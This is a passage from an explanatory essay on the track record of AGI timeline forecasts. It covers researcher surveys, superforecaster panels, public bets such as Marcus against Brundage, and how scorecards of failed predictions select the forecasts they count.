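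The research group AI Impacts then ran three larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 responses to the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 to the third. Some respondents instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The table shows when the estimated chance reached 50% in each survey.

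| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) originally gave 2059 for tasks, and a later recalculation added a year.)

In 2023, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents were asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering about all of them, which may have made them think harder about the difficulties. Some may also have imagined firms replacing their workers, although the question was only about feasibility.

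A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing. The others gave its chance of existing after a given number of years. The 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first version and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so the published date of 2047 combines them.

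Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, respondents seem to have changed their general outlook much more than their expectations of any particular advance. Their overall forecast moved 13 years earlier, while the expected dates for the 32 specific tasks included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average.

Some of those expectations were far too cautious. In 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, reports the company's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Although a mathematician steered the Riemann proof, 2050 now looks much too late.

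### Asking about method, and asking a panel

In early 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers whether "scaling up current approaches" would produce AGI. More than three-quarters thought it unlikely, according to Barfield. This is good evidence that most academics rejected the maximalist claim about method, but it is not conclusive, because "current approaches" may or may not include the training behind reasoning models, which were then only a few months old. Someone could also reject scaling and still expect AGI within ten years, as LeCun did.

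Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that researchers very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join AI companies. If so, surveys of academics include too few optimists, and surveys of company staff would include too many. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that surveys of AI researchers attract people optimistic about their field.

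The Forecasting Research Institute tries to reduce such problems by questioning the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

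Strictly, the panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expected the others to keep arguing about definitions would have reason to give a later date than the one they expected for the AI itself. Critics had found a similar confusion in the panel's first report between the chance of an event and predictions of how panellists would later judge it. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* include thanks for correcting this.

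Another critique, *A major flaw*, objects that panellists had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for "none of these". It also mentions an estimate of the risk of human extinction that changed 750,000-fold depending on how the question was formatted. People seem to have no settled number in mind when they answer such questions.

The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. METR's November figure of about 40 hours at 50% success suggests roughly eight hours at 80%, so models may already have reached that milestone. This is a reason to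 put less trust in a date of 2050 for AGI, though it doesn't refute it.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters had already underestimated AI in the same institute's earlier work. In 2022 it invited 169 superforecasters and specialists to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to test whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change one another's minds. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the rest of the century.

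*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
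| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Even Yudkowsky had given AI only a 16% chance of winning gold by 2025, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post about his bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had put the chance of AI solving the contest's hardest problem by then at only 4%. AI didn't solve it in 2025, but several systems got perfect scores in 2026.

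The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule either. The rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. This result supports using trend lines such as METR's over two or three years, but it provides little evidence about whether they will hold for ten.

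The organisers also hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk to trust, but the most accurate participants were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate. Superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad therefore does not show that they are wrong about the risk of extinction. One of the next questions to resolve is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

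People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming test and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

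Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how well those scores measure progress towards AGI. If that is where the two sides disagree, predicting the scores correctly won't settle the question.

### A bet that ended early

In April 2022 an online post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet against this view. They would win if no more than one of these seven things happened by the deadline:

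- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test.
- AI wins gold at the mathematics olympiad.
- A company trains one model with about $1 billion worth of hardware, or with more than 10³⁰ operations.
- A robot loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably and almost as fast as a person.
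- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One person accepted the bet at even odds with a deadline at the start of 2026, and another accepted a version that ran to 2030. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December of that year. Even without conceding, they would have lost the first bet, since models passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached olympiad gold in 2025.

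Barnett attributed his mistake partly to relying on descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he read the problems, he judged that about 80% needed only routine methods. The earlier record of 6.9% had come from a small, old model. On MMLU, random guessing already earned 25%. Of the seven predictions, he still thought only the one about the dishwasher was fundamentally right.

Barnett moved his median date for AI transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. He thought the most likely date was the mid-2030s, but allowed for wars, regulation and other problems that could delay it by decades. A forecaster can therefore give a late median while considering an early arrival quite likely.

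Such bets are awkward for people who expect a catastrophe, because winnings are worth little if the world ends. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this in a bet with Yudkowsky by paying him in advance. Yudkowsky has to pay back a larger sum if humanity survives to 2030. A person who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance also has no obvious reason to accept an even bet. Barnett and Besiroglu answered that their seven milestones fell well short of AGI and should seem much more likely.

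Besiroglu later took the optimistic side of another bet. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt gave him three-to-one odds that AI would not, by 2030, write papers on its own that were as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying, less than a year after the bet, that he expected to lose.

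### Marcus against Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by that date. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. At those odds, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than about a 91% chance of winning. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities.

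A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. A single system need not do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The judges can also accept a task that nobody has attempted, if AI could do it for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The list leaves out physical work, because neither man wanted the result to depend on robots.

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, agreed with Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In August 2026 Cotra reviewed ten of her forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and found that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. The table combines their findings with the test results and proofs of late 2026.

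| Task, shortened | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without inventing anything | Little direct evidence |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Promising: Taylor thought AI could perhaps do this in 2025 |
| Write engaging obituaries of newspaper quality without invented facts | Mixed: some leading models still often guess when they lack a fact |
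| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Strong: high scores on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Mixed, because of the same guessing |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Mixed: AI can finish week-long software tasks, but only about half the time |
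| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Weak: in August, Cotra still considered AI agents' writing poor |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Little direct evidence |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | Mixed: the Riemann proof, which a mathematician steered |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Strong: the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of checkable code |

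Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so failing at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would be enough. Discoveries look like his best chance of the three, though the judges would have to accept work done with less human guidance than the Riemann proof. They might also doubt that a proof nobody can read has changed anyone's thinking. For the last task, the two men agreed that AI must convert 20 papers out of 20, which requires reliability as well as skill. The bet is still open, as is Kapor's with Kurzweil.

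### Kokotajlo's scenario and Brooks's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, long before *AI 2027* and more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected popular chatbots, models that reason in several steps, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Some of his dates were too late. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human opponents in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has happened much less than he imagined.

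This is an unusually good record for such a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because people remember the scenario that came close and forget the others written that year. A story also gives no probabilities, so readers have to decide how much each miss should count.

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, who built robots without central plans, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. For most he gave the earliest year in which something could happen, and for some a year by which it would. He expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He also expected the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027.

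Brooks's predictions about cars and robots have done well, since both arrived more slowly than many companies had promised. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2048" is wrong only if the event happens before then, and it counts as correct even if the event never happens. His scorecard is therefore good evidence that he was not too pessimistic about those subjects, but weaker evidence that his dates are close. Most of his list also concerns machines in the physical world, so it is a poor guide to work done on a computer. His prediction about the next big thing arguably came true with language models, although these are a form of deep learning.

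### Failed forecasts and how scorecards select them

Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He used AGI to mean a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. Taylor counts both forecasts as wrong, as well as a third that AI would replace half of white-collar jobs within about six months.

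A wrong forecast can be closer to the truth than a cautious one. Aidan McLau, another enthusiast, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. An AI first solved one in 2026, but the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected this to happen around 2050. A list of failed predictions for 2025 would still include McLau's forecast and omit the researchers'.

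AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found in September that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. But the ledger was designed to collect the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over eighteen months and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen.

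In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor and the Ledger both count this forecast as a miss, but it also fits Todd's rule. Anthropic's own figure passed 90% in September 2026, eighteen months after he spoke, though other companies' figures may differ and lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

Timing also affects which forecasts a scorecard can include. Suppose that 100 people predict AGI, five for each year from 2024 to 2043, and it arrives in 2034. At the end of 2025, a scorecard would show ten failures and no successes, even though the group's middle date was almost exactly right. The 95 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied had a similar problem, because the boldest could be checked first.

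The choice of milestones can favour maximalists instead. Planned Obsolescence points out that tasks that are easy to specify are easier than average for AI. AI reached Cotra's mathematical milestones well ahead of schedule, but she found no sign that it could organise a wedding for 100 guests. A contest made up mostly of benchmarks will therefore make AI progress look faster than one that includes a lot of ordinary work that is hard to specify.

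### Changes of mind in 2026

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people who had published at least two dated forecasts, so that changes in who was forecasting would not be mistaken for changes of opinion. Most of those who revised their forecasts during 2025 moved AGI later, but everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Because the forecasters defined AGI somewhat differently, the size of each change is less reliable than its direction.

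Forecasters continued to move their dates earlier. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates into 2027 that same month. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, decided in October 2026 that he had underestimated the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts changed their views less. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

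These changes were not independent, because the forecasters were reacting to much the same news about time horizons and Anthropic's models. The swing to later dates in 2025 is another reason for caution, because people who moved their forecasts later one year and earlier the next may have given too much weight to the latest results. Well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since anyone who expects to move to an earlier date should do so at once.

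A group's single date can also hide wide disagreement. Sentinel once listed its forecasters' individual medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle value is 2031, and it would still be 2031 if the most sceptical forecaster had said 2032 instead of 2050.
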